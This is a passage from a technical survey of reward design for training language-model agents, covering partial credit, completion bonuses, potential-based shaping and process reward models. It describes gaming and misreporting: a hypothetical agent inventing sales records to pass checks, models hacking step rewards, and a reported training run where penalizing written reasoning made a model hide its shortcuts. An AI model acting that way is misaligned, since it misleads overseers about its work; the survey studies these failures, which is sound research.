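Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, got better results from partial credit by changing how much each test counts. They point out that most tests are easy. For 53% of the problems in one large collection, their model passed more than nine-tenths of the tests at least 80% of the time before training. Because easy tests are so numerous, they dominate the pass rate, and a program scores above average mainly by passing more of them.

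Their method, VeRPO, calculates the weight of test *j* as

*w*ⱼ = exp(−*αρ*ⱼ) / (*N*ⱼ + *δ*)

where *ρ*ⱼ is the share of programs in the group that pass the test, *N*ⱼ is an estimate of how many tests have a similar pass rate, and *δ* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose 90% of the programs pass each of nine easy tests and 10% pass a single hard one. Dividing by *N*ⱼ makes the nine easy tests together count about as much as the hard one. The numerator then shifts more weight to the hard test, by an amount that depends on *α*. VeRPO also adds a separate reward for passing all the tests.

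Compared with GRPO with a reward only for passing every test, VeRPO raised the average success rate on six benchmarks by 1.3 percentage points when the model had one attempt per problem. When the model could revise its program up to three times after seeing test results, the gain was 3.1 points. The largest gain was on Codeforces problems, where success rose from 31.6% to 40.4%. Without credit for individual tests, VeRPO reached 34.7%, so this credit accounts for about 6 of the 9 points. The rest presumably comes from its other changes, such as a higher reward for succeeding in fewer attempts.

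The two studies conflict less than they seem to from these numbers. Wang and colleagues also tested the plain pass rate, which did worse than the all-tests reward on three of five benchmarks. Most of their improvement came when the model could revise its work, which Li and colleagues did not test. Partial credit for tests can evidently help, but only with carefully chosen weights and an additional reward for full success. No matter the weights, a nearly correct program that fails every test still earns nothing.

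### Tests compared with dependent subgoals

These programming results apply only partly to tasks like the sales forecast, because no test is a prerequisite of another. Each test runs the same program on a different input, so a failure on negative numbers doesn't invalidate the program's correct answers for positive numbers. A high pass rate may be a poor guide to how close the program is to a full solution, but each pass still shows that the program handled that input correctly.

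In a chain of subgoals, failing one step changes what it means to pass a later one. The forecast in run B passes its check because the method suits the file the agent supplied, even though the data in that file is made up. The agent can also make later checks easier to pass by inventing records without the duplicates, missing dates or odd column names that make the real ones harder to clean.

Changing the weights does not solve this. In the sales forecast, run B earns more than run C unless cleaning, forecasting and reporting all have a weight of zero, and then the trainer no longer rewards those steps. VeRPO's formula could make the problem worse. If most rollouts fail at the login and report it honestly, few pass the downstream checks, so the formula would treat those checks as hard and give them extra weight. This would increase the reward for the rare rollout that invented its data.

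The problem is smaller when the environment enforces the order of the subgoals, which may be why an unordered checklist can work in the simulated households of *Explorer-Zero*.

### A bonus for finishing

Trainers can reduce the appeal of partial credit by reserving a large part of the reward for completing the whole task. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, use such a formula to score agents on 175 tasks in a simulated software company:

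score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent passed every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

Some of the checkpoints depend on each other. In one task, for example, the agent has to copy a code repository, build the program and then start it as a server. The best model tested completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average score of 39.3%, so it earned about a quarter of the points on the tasks it failed.

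Xu and colleagues designed the formula for evaluation, but a trainer could use it as a reward. Run A would get 1, runs B and D would get 0.4, and run C would get 0.1. In a group of these four, run B's advantage falls from +0.33 to −0.23, so training discourages inventing the records. Training discourages run C more, because its advantage is −1.15.

The bonus also gives the agent more reason to fix the underlying problem. Suppose the agent can either invent the records immediately or try to repair the login and report the failure if the repair doesn't work. A successful repair leads to run A.

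| Share of the reward reserved for completion | Run B | Run C | Chance of repair above which trying pays better than inventing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.2 | 75% |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.02 | 6% |

With a large enough bonus, even a small chance of repairing the login is worth taking. But run B gets four times as much reward as run C in every row, so an agent that cannot repair the login still gets more for inventing the records than for reporting the failure. An agent gets the most reward by trying the repair first and inventing the records if the repair fails.

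In group-relative training that divides by the standard deviation, the bonus has no effect on a group without a full success. In the earlier example of two rollouts like B and two like C, reserving half the reward for completion lowers B's reward from 0.8 to 0.4 and C's from 0.2 to 0.1, but after the division the advantages are still +1 and −1. If the trainer leaves out the division, the advantages shrink from ±0.3 to ±0.15 but keep their signs. The bonus therefore gives the least protection on the hardest tasks, where full successes are rare and partial credit supplies most of the training signal.

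## Reward shaping that keeps the original goal

Additive partial credit lets the agent keep the rewards it earns along the way, which is why run B outscores run C. Potential-based shaping also rewards progress, but it cancels those extra rewards by the end of the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding rewards of this form doesn't change which behavior is best.

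The trainer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. A state is the situation the agent is in, including the files it has produced so far. When the agent moves from *s* to a new state *s*′, it receives an extra reward on top of the task's own:

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

The discount factor γ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. When γ = 1, the extra reward is the change in potential.

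### Why the extra rewards cancel

Suppose a rollout passes through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃. The discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] = γ³Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₀)

The potentials of *s*₁ and *s*₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, as do the intermediate potentials on a path of any length. If the potential is zero wherever a rollout ends, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. The agent can't influence its starting state, so shaping changes the total reward of every rollout from that state by the same amount, and the best policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) stays the best.

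The argument also works from any state along the way. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then acts optimally. According to *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), shaping changes this to *Q*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*). Since Φ(*s*) is the same for every action, subtracting it doesn't change how the actions rank.

The proof requires the potential to stay fixed during training, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the potential may depend on the history of states, so it can account for the subgoals an agent has already met. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change other than potential-based shaping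 or rescaling the original reward can make a worse policy earn the most reward.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) give the best-known example of progress rewards that don't cancel. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, they trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. When they rewarded progress toward the goal, the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly. Suppose each lap takes the bicycle 5 meters closer to the goal and then 5 meters away. A reward of 1 for each meter gained, with no penalty for meters lost, gives the agent 5 per lap. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal and γ = 1, the agent receives +5 and then −5, for a total of 0 per lap.

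### Two potentials for the sales forecast

The potential for a task with prerequisites could be the true chance that the agent will complete the whole task from its current state, or the share of subgoals that have passed their own checks. The table applies both potentials to run D, in which the agent counts refunds as sales. It uses γ = 1 and made-up chances of success.

| What happens in run D | Chance of success | Extra reward | Share of subgoals | Extra reward |
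|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | | 0 | |
| Agent fetches the records | 0.60 | +0.20 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Agent counts refunds as sales | 0.10 | −0.50 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Agent fits the forecast | 0.10 | 0 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| Agent writes the report | 0.10 | 0 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| Agent updates the software list | 0.10 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| Agent submits; the rollout ends | 0 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Total | | −0.40 | | 0 |

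Each total equals minus the starting potential, as the theorem requires.

When the potential is the chance of success, the penalty falls on the cleaning mistake itself. The chance stays at 10% afterward because the agent might still notice the refunds. Forecasting from the wrong numbers doesn't make success any likelier, so it earns nothing. If the agent found the error after fitting the forecast and cleaned the records again, the chance might rise to 80%, and the repair would earn +0.70. The correct software list earns nothing either, because it can't rescue a task that pays only for full success. (A potential built from the dependency graph can treat such independent work differently.)

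With the share of subgoals as the potential, the mistake brings no immediate penalty, and each later step adds 0.2 to the reward. Submitting then takes away all the shaping reward the agent has received. If a training method adds up all the later rewards for each step, these gains and the final loss cancel. But many methods discount distant rewards heavily or rely on a learned prediction of them, which is poor early in training. These methods may at first encourage the agent to continue with bad records.

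Q-learning keeps a running estimate of each *Q*(*s*, *a*). Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has exactly the same effect as adding Φ(*s*) to those estimates before training starts. If the potential is the share of subgoals completed, the agent starts out valuing a finished report on wrong numbers at 0.8 and has to learn from experience that it is worth far less. Wiewiora warns that a badly chosen potential can make learning slow. If the starting estimates are too low, reaching the goal even once may take a time that grows exponentially with the number of states and actions.

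### Taking the credit back at the end

Shaping differs from additive partial credit in its final subtraction. In run B, the share of subgoals climbs to 0.8 as the agent cleans, forecasts and reports on invented records, while in run C it climbs only to 0.2. Setting the potential to zero at the end subtracts these gains, so both runs finish with 0. If the trainer omits this subtraction, the runs keep 0.8 and 0.2, as they would under additive partial credit.

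*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why shaping is easy to get wrong. Shaping normally subtracts each state's potential at the next step, but the last state has no next step. The trainer therefore has to set the last state's potential to zero, even if the agent stops halfway or runs out of time.

Some researchers deliberately leave the final potential above zero. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that with a final potential of zero, all rollouts that miss the goal get the same return. Its method drops this requirement to speed up learning, at the risk of changing the best policy.

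When γ = 1, correct shaping has no effect on the basic form of GRPO, which gives each rollout a single advantage. The shaping adds the same −Φ(*s*₀) to the return of every rollout in the group, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. A group of sixteen failures still gives the model nothing to learn from. Shaping that satisfies the theorem can therefore help only if the training method gives separate credit to separate steps. It also can't give run C a higher return than run B, because the original reward gives both of them zero.

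### Progress as a change in the chance of success

Trainers don't know the true chance of success, but they can estimate it by having a model finish the task many times from the same point. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) does this for mathematics problems. It measures a step's progress by how much the step changes the chance of reaching a correct final answer, rather than labeling the step itself correct or incorrect.

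They call the model that finishes the solutions the prover, and recommend using a different model from the one being trained. A standard update already compares each action's expected result with the average result from the same state, so adding the trained model's own progress gives the same update as the outcome reward alone.

The prover should be neither too weak nor too strong. One way to make a stronger prover is to let the model try *K* times and keep the best answer. If each try succeeds with probability *q*, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*K*. Suppose a good step raises *q* from 10% to 30%. With four tries, the chance of success rises from 34% to 76%, so the step stands out. With 32 tries, it rises only from 97% to nearly 100%. In the sales forecast, a very strong prover might clean the original records again, so run D's mistake would hardly lower the prover's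 chance of success and would receive almost no penalty.

Setlur and colleagues trained a separate model to predict the prover's progress and added its predictions to the outcome reward. On Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, test accuracy was more than 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone, and training needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. A 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models. When the reward was a strong prover's chance of success instead of the change in that chance, the trained models only rephrased the question, because rephrasing keeps the chance high without bringing the answer any closer.

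Their method doesn't satisfy the shaping theorem, because it credits each step with its own progress and doesn't subtract losses at later steps. A useful step can earn credit even when the solution fails. This helps the model explore, but it also removes the cancellation that preserves the original goal.

Later methods are designed to estimate progress with less computation. *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (2026) probes the model's confidence and correctness partway through a mathematical solution, without training another model. It uses the results to discourage needless checking and switching from a right answer to a wrong one. *T2SPO* (2026) uses a ready-made prediction model to estimate an agent's progress from earlier successful runs. It reports higher success rates than GRPO on the household tasks of ALFWorld and the shopping tasks of WebShop.

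### Splitting the final reward among the steps

Wang, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *SPA-RL*, trained a progress estimator for agents without sampling new continuations from every step. They ran their starting agent ten times on each training task. They then trained a language model to score every step so that the scores in a rollout add up to its final reward:

*ĉ*₁ + *ĉ*₂ + … + *ĉ*ₙ ≈ *R*

Each score *ĉ* is the change in a learned potential, which starts at 0 and ends at the predicted final reward. The scores replace the final reward during training. For run D, a good estimator would give the fetch a positive score and the faulty cleaning a negative one. The method also gives a reward of 0.5 for every action the environment can carry out.

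They trained a model with 3 billion parameters using PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which learns to predict future rewards and limits how much each update can change the model. These are the results on 134 unseen ALFWorld tasks:

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Imitation of successful runs only (starting agent) | 73.1% |
| PPO with the final reward only | 73.9% |
| SPA-RL without the bonus for executable actions | 77.6% |
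| SPA-RL without the progress scores | 77.6% |
| Full SPA-RL | 79.1% |

The full method completed 106 tasks and ordinary PPO completed 99, a modest difference for a test of this size. Using either part alone completed 104, so the simple bonus helped as much as the learned scores. On WebShop and VirtualHome, another household simulator, the full method beat the closest alternative by 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points. Dividing the final reward equally among the steps, or giving them random amounts, did no better than ordinary PPO, so how the reward is split seems to matter.

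Wang and colleagues argue that the progress scores leave the original objective unchanged because they add up to the final reward, but this argument doesn't cover the bonus. Ignoring discounting, two executable actions that achieve nothing earn as much as completing the task, so an agent could increase its reward by wandering around the house, much as the bicycle agent did by circling. The agent still improved, perhaps because its reinforcement learning lasted only one pass through the data.

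### What breaks the guarantee in language-model training

Errors in a learned potential don't break the theorem as long as the potential stays fixed, ends at zero, and is added to the true final reward. In *SPA-RL*, the learned scores replace the final reward, so an error in their total changes the reward the agent receives. If the estimator overrated run B's report and predicted a final reward of 0.7, run B would receive 0.7. The estimator learned from the starting agent's rollouts, which may contain few invented records, so it might miss a trick the agent learns later. Retraining the estimator as the agent trains would help, but the classical proof doesn't cover a potential that changes.

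Clipping can also keep the shaping rewards from cancelling out. Some trainers clip extreme rewards. If the potential is the share of subgoals completed and rewards are clipped at −0.5, the final −0.8 in run B becomes −0.5. Run B then ends at 0.3, while run C, whose final −0.2 is within the limit, still ends at 0. PPO also clips the change in an action's probability. Shaping shifts the scores of all actions in a state equally, and in an ordinary update this shift averages to zero. With PPO's clipping, the shift can affect which actions reach the limit, so the average may no longer be zero. This problem disappears if the baseline that PPO subtracts already includes the potential.

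The clearest evidence of damage concerns normalization within groups. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) had agents predict what they would observe next and rewarded each change in their accuracy. These rewards could total at most 0.1 per rollout, while completing an ALFWorld task earned a reward of 10. All eleven runs that combined this reward with GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation still collapsed. On ALFWorld, the agents ended up completing almost no tasks, although their predictions were almost perfect.

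When every rollout in a group fails, almost all the differences in reward come from the small extra rewards. As with partial credit, the division then cancels their size, so making them smaller doesn't weaken their effect. Wang capped their total at 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and the final success rate was 1% or less each time. The software also normalized the rewards of individual steps rather than the totals for whole rollouts, so rewards that canceled out over a rollout could still produce large advantages.

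The prediction reward did not meet the theorem's conditions, because its potential depended on the agent's own predictions. But dividing by the standard deviation would magnify the step rewards from a valid potential in the same way. When Wang removed only this division, success returned to the level of training without the prediction reward but did not rise measurably above that level.

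## Outcome rewards and process rewards

The scoring rules so far need a verifier that checks whether the agent met each subgoal, or at least whether the final result is right. Many intermediate steps have no such verifier. The trainer can then use an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result, or a process reward, which also depends on someone's judgment of the steps. Researchers first compared the two on mathematics problems, where a step is usually one line of a written solution.

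### Teaching a model to judge steps

People can't read every rollout in a large training run, so trainers use a process reward model, a language model trained to estimate whether each step is correct. An outcome reward model is trained only on whether complete solutions reached the right answer.

People can label the steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. A major mistake was a step that gave incorrect information or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. The team removed about 20% of the data, mostly because annotators disagreed or the problem was ambiguous, which left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 labeled steps.

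In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current process reward model. The model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions, so the labels corrected its mistakes.

Labels can also come from continuations sampled after each step, like those in *Rewarding Progress*, with the share that reach the right answer as the label. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM among the methods that label steps this way. No one has to read the steps, but the label measures the chance of success from a step, not whether the step is correct. In run D of the sales forecast, a person would mark the miscounted refunds as a mistake. If a model continuing from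 there corrected the mistake in three of eight attempts, the same step would score 0.375. A correct step in a harder task could easily score lower.

Lightman and colleagues score a whole solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that its steps are correct. For example, four steps with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.95 give a score of 0.08. This is a softer version of the all-or-nothing formula, since one step that is almost certainly wrong brings the whole score close to zero.

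### The first experiments

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a language model with 70 billion parameters to solve grade-school math word problems. In the outcome-based approach, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it to imitate those with the right final answer. In the process-based approach, they trained it to imitate solutions written by people. They also added reward models, which chose among 96 solutions at test time and, in some versions, guided further training.

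People checked the reasoning behind 200 right answers from each system:

| Training | How the system chose its answer | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
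| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The outcome-based and process-based approaches gave similar final answers, but the outcome-based model more often reached the right answer through bad reasoning. The estimates of flawed reasoning are noisy. The 19.8% figure drops to 7.9% if both raters had to find an error and rises to 31.7% if only one did.

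The last two rows come closest to comparing outcome and process rewards as training rewards, and their results are almost the same. The outcome reward model had apparently learned to check steps without any step labels. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the final answer to check it. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer.

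Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder competition problems and a base version of GPT-4. Their best process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. They also compared three ways of choosing from 100 solutions per question on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. The process reward model chose correctly on 72.9%, the outcome reward model on 63.8% and a majority vote on 61.3%.

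These two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They used the large process reward model instead of human labelers and gave the same solutions either step labels or outcome labels. Step labels worked better at every amount of data they tried, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem.

This experiment tested how well reward models select among finished solutions. The model that wrote the solutions stayed the same, and Lightman and colleagues deliberately left reinforcement learning for later. A reward model used for selection only has to rank the solutions it is given. In training, the model that writes the solutions changes in response to the scores and can learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates. A reward model that selects well may therefore still work poorly for training.

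### Why DeepSeek rewarded only outcomes

The best-known success of outcome rewards is R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training it with GRPO, using one reward for a correct result and another for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek's researchers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether the models judged outcomes or steps, because they had found that such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining the models also takes more computing power and complicates the process. The researchers had tried process reward models early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history from DeepSeek's report, adds that they gave these up partly because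 it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning or to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

*Stop Summation* (2025) also reports this kind of hacking. A model trained on the sum of its step scores learned to write steps of thinking about the problem without solving it. With a different baseline, solutions with more steps lost more reward, so the model learned to put everything into one very long step. A process reward model can't locate an error in a solution that has only one step. Adding a reward for verified answers helped, but a run that also doubled the process rewards still collapsed at training step 365.

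DeepSeek's objection about reward hacking applies to any learned judge, including one that sees only the outcome. For general questions without checkable answers, its researchers used a learned model of human preferences, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to hacking. The objection applies much less to a task step that ordinary code can check, such as whether a file matches the records in a database. R1-Zero's results also come from tasks with reliable checks on the final result. They show that outcome rewards can be enough for such tasks, but not that good step rewards would have done worse.

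### Recovering step rewards from totals

It seems natural that learning from final scores alone should take far more data than learning from a score for every step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under certain conditions the difference is limited. Suppose a trainer has a fixed collection of rollouts, each of *H* steps, and knows only each rollout's total reward *R*. The trainer looks for a function *r̂* that gives every step a score, choosing it to minimize the sum over all rollouts of

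(*r̂*₁ + *r̂*₂ + … + *r̂*_H − *R*)²

The fitted scores then take the place of the missing step rewards. (*SPA-RL*, described in the previous section, trains its progress estimator on the same principle.) For a new policy, the difference between its expected reward under the fitted scores and its true expected reward is at most about

*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* × *L* / *N*)

Here *N* is the number of rollouts, and *L* grows slowly with the number of candidate scoring functions and with the confidence the trainer wants. *C* measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new policy reaches that state and takes that action to how often the data-collecting policy did. If the new policy reaches some state and takes some action there ten times as often as the data-collecting policy did, *C* is at least 10.

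The fitted scores may be wrong for individual steps even when the totals are right, because an error of +0.3 on one step can cancel an error of −0.3 on another. A new policy might combine the steps so that the errors no longer cancel. The proof rules out large errors of this kind by using states that many rollouts share. Suppose many rollouts reach the same cleaned file by different routes and then continue in different ways. If the error depended on the route, some of the totals would be visibly wrong. The error up to that file must therefore be nearly the same for every route, so the scores still add up correctly when a new policy combines a route with a different continuation.

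Coverage of single steps is much easier to get than coverage of whole rollouts. For example, a task might have fifty steps, each with two possible actions that lead to the same next state. If the old policy chose at random and the new one always takes the first action, the new policy takes each of its actions only twice as often as the old one did, so *C* is 2. But it produces its full sequence of fifty actions 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) times as often.

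Language models often lose this advantage. If the state is the entire text so far, then once two rollouts diverge, they never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that step coverage then essentially becomes coverage of whole rollouts. In the fifty-step example, *C* would rise from 2 to 2⁵⁰, making the bound too loose to be useful. Standard bounds for learning from true step rewards depend on *C* in the same way.

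The condition also fails if the new policy does something the old one never did. If no rollout in the data contains invented records, *C* is infinite for an agent that invents them, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the fitted scores for run B.

Even with good coverage, a task twice as long needs eight times as many rollouts to keep the same bound. The theorem also assumes the data already exists, so it doesn't address how an agent gets its first success, which is the main difficulty with all-or-nothing rewards on long tasks.

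Jia and colleagues also studied step rewards estimated from continuations. They proved that rewarding each step by how much it changes a fixed model's expected result leads to the same best policy as the original reward. This agrees with the shaping theorem, with the expected result as the potential. Rewarding the expected result itself can lead to a worse policy.

### Step rewards for agents

Agents avoid one of DeepSeek's difficulties because their steps have clear boundaries. An agent acts in turns, each usually ending with a tool call. Ren and colleagues also found that a search agent's expected reward changes mostly from one turn to the next, which supports rewarding turns separately. Judging a turn is harder than identifying one. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that the correctness of a single action is often unclear in agent tasks, so trainers have to estimate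 it from the eventual outcome.

That paper proposes checking steps with code where possible. Each operation specifies the kinds of input it takes and output it returns, and a program checks that the step matches them. This check needs no human labels and no learned judge that the agent could fool. It can catch a malformed table, but it would pass the invented file in run B because that file has the right columns and plausible monthly figures.

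*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) introduced iStar, which gets step rewards from outcomes without a separate check for each step. As Zhang explains, it compares successful rollouts with failed ones. A scoring model learns to make the actions in successful rollouts more likely and those in failed rollouts less likely. The reward for an action *a* is then based on

log(*p*(*a*) / *p*₀(*a*))

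where *p* is the probability that the scoring model gives the action and *p*₀ is the probability under a reference model. An action that the scoring model considers twice as likely as the reference model does gets +0.69, and one that it considers a quarter as likely gets −1.39. These logarithms add up over a rollout, so training on whole rollouts also produces a score for every turn.

Training alternates between the scoring model and the agent, so the scores can keep up with the agent's new behavior. The agent's update combines an outcome-based advantage for the whole rollout with an advantage for each step. According to Zhang, the method doesn't need to replay the environment, so it works on live websites and other systems that a trainer can't reset. Zhang also describes StepAgent, which infers step rewards from expert demonstrations and suits tasks where people have recorded themselves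 using a website or tool.

Learned step scores may help only a little, as in *SPA-RL*, and scores derived from outcomes can't correct a bad outcome check. If the verifier accepts run B's report, the rollout counts as a success, and iStar's scoring model learns to favor the turn in which the agent invented the records. If the verifier rejects the report, the scoring model learns only that the rollout as a whole was worse than a successful one. How it divides the blame between inventing the records and competently cleaning them depends on which other rollouts it is trained on.

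Judging the steps directly can avoid this problem. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant that learns from users' overall satisfaction and might steer them toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people judge each action by itself, an action earns nothing extra for changing how they will rate the assistant later. Similarly, a judge who knows that the database login failed can reject the invented records even if the final report is convincing. However, the judge has to understand the work, which Uesato and colleagues accept is a drawback.

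### When training penalizes written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a trainer might want to judge that text too. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of Google's models, describes an accident that shows the danger. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for reward hacking mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning.

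According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

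In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often. This is good evidence that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts, but weaker evidence that it made the model take more of them, since hacking often increases during training anyway. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

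Uesato and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that written reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect how a model reaches its answer. In a mathematics problem, the written solution is at least part of the work the user wants, whereas an agent's notes to itself are mainly useful as evidence of what it is doing. If training penalizes run B's agent for writing "I'll make up the figures", the agent can stop writing the sentence and still make up the figures. Comparing its file with the database's log would reveal the made-up figures in either case.

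### Three scores for the same forecast

In these experiments, outcome rewards were enough to produce correct answers when a reliable check existed. Judging individual steps helped most with the quality of the reasoning and with choosing among solutions. But the term "process reward" covers several rules for scoring a step that is sound in itself but builds on an earlier mistake.

A trainer who has decided to reward steps still has to choose a rule for judging them, because different rules can score the same step differently. In run D, the agent applies a good forecasting method to sales figures that wrongly include refunds. A judge who looks only at the forecasting would reward this step. A judge who asks whether all the work so far is correct would reject it, as Uesato and colleagues' labels do for everything after the first major mistake. A reward for the change in the chance of success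 would be zero, as in the earlier table.

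## Scoring the steps that follow the first error

A step that relies on a false premise can be logically valid but still wrong. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a solution that calculates *x* = 2 when *x* is 3. The algebra that follows may be valid but still use the wrong number. The forecast in run D has the same problem.

Researchers have often avoided the problem by stopping at the first error. In the second phase of their labeling, Lightman and colleagues ended the task as soon as a labeler marked a step as wrong, so later steps got no label. Zheng and colleagues, who call the correctness of later steps ambiguous, built a test in which a model only has to find the earliest error.

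Even the first error can be hard to find. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three people with doctoral-level training in mathematics, and added up to two more if those three disagreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three people agreed. Among the flawed solutions they kept, the first three people agreed on 67% of the grade-school problems but only 48% of the hardest ones. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) includes one reason for this in its instructions to the model, which say that a solution based on a misread problem can look fine for several steps before the answer comes out wrong.

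### Credit for the steps before the first error

A trainer can reward the correct steps at the start of a failed solution and penalize everything from the first error onward. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) do this for mathematics with a method called VPPO (Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization). They call the correct opening steps the good prefix.

Of 3,000 failed solutions from a training run, 88% began with at least one correct step, and the good prefix averaged 34% of the solution. On 8 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2025 competition, the researchers' model failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from a good prefix. However, the model got 32 continuations from every prefix, so it had up to 1,024 tries at a problem instead of 32. The test therefore shows that a good prefix can lead to a right answer, but it doesn't measure how much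 the prefix helps.

VPPO works as follows:

1. The model writes its solution in numbered steps.
2. If the final answer is right, every token gets a value of 1.
3. If the answer is wrong, a process reward model scores the steps. The first step with a score below 0.8 counts as the first error.
4. Tokens in the good prefix get 0.5, and tokens from the error onward get 0.
5. The trainer averages the values within each solution, averages those results over the group, and subtracts the group's average from every token's value.

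For example, suppose all four solutions in a group fail and the good prefix makes up 40% of each. Each solution averages 0.2, so tokens in the good prefixes have an advantage of +0.3 and the later tokens have −0.2. With an all-or-nothing reward, the model would learn nothing from this group. If two of the four succeed, the group's average rises to 0.6, and even the good prefixes of the failures get −0.1. For a model that is already instruction-tuned, Liu and colleagues raise such negative values to zero.

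The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks. The middle column shows results for a method that blends the average step score with the final result and gives every token in a solution the same advantage.

| Starting model | GRPO, final answer only | Step scores averaged into one reward | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
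| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

VPPO's gains over GRPO are small but consistent. Averaging the step scores into one reward did worse than ignoring them, so a process reward model may be more useful for locating an error than for supplying a number to maximize.

On 1,700 failed solutions from *ProcessBench*, the process reward model correctly located the first error 63% of the time. It placed the error too early in 25% of cases, too late in 7%, and found no error in the rest. Early detection is harmful because it penalizes correct steps, although Liu and colleagues regard only late detection as harmful, since it rewards wrong steps.

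VPPO doesn't check solutions that reach the right answer, so they get full reward even if they contain mistakes. Zheng and colleagues found mistakes in 3.5% of the solutions that reached the right answer on grade-school problems, and in 52% of those on their hardest problems.

The model also learned to exploit the numbered steps. An error anywhere in a long step excludes the whole step from the good prefix, so the model could earn more credit by splitting it into many short steps and keeping the harmless sentences before the mistake. Liu and colleagues reduced this by giving no reward for the last tokens of the good prefix, as many as the problem statement contains. This raised the smaller base model's average from 34.4% to 35.4%, so more than half of its gain over GRPO depends on this change.

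### When prefix rewards save the most attempts

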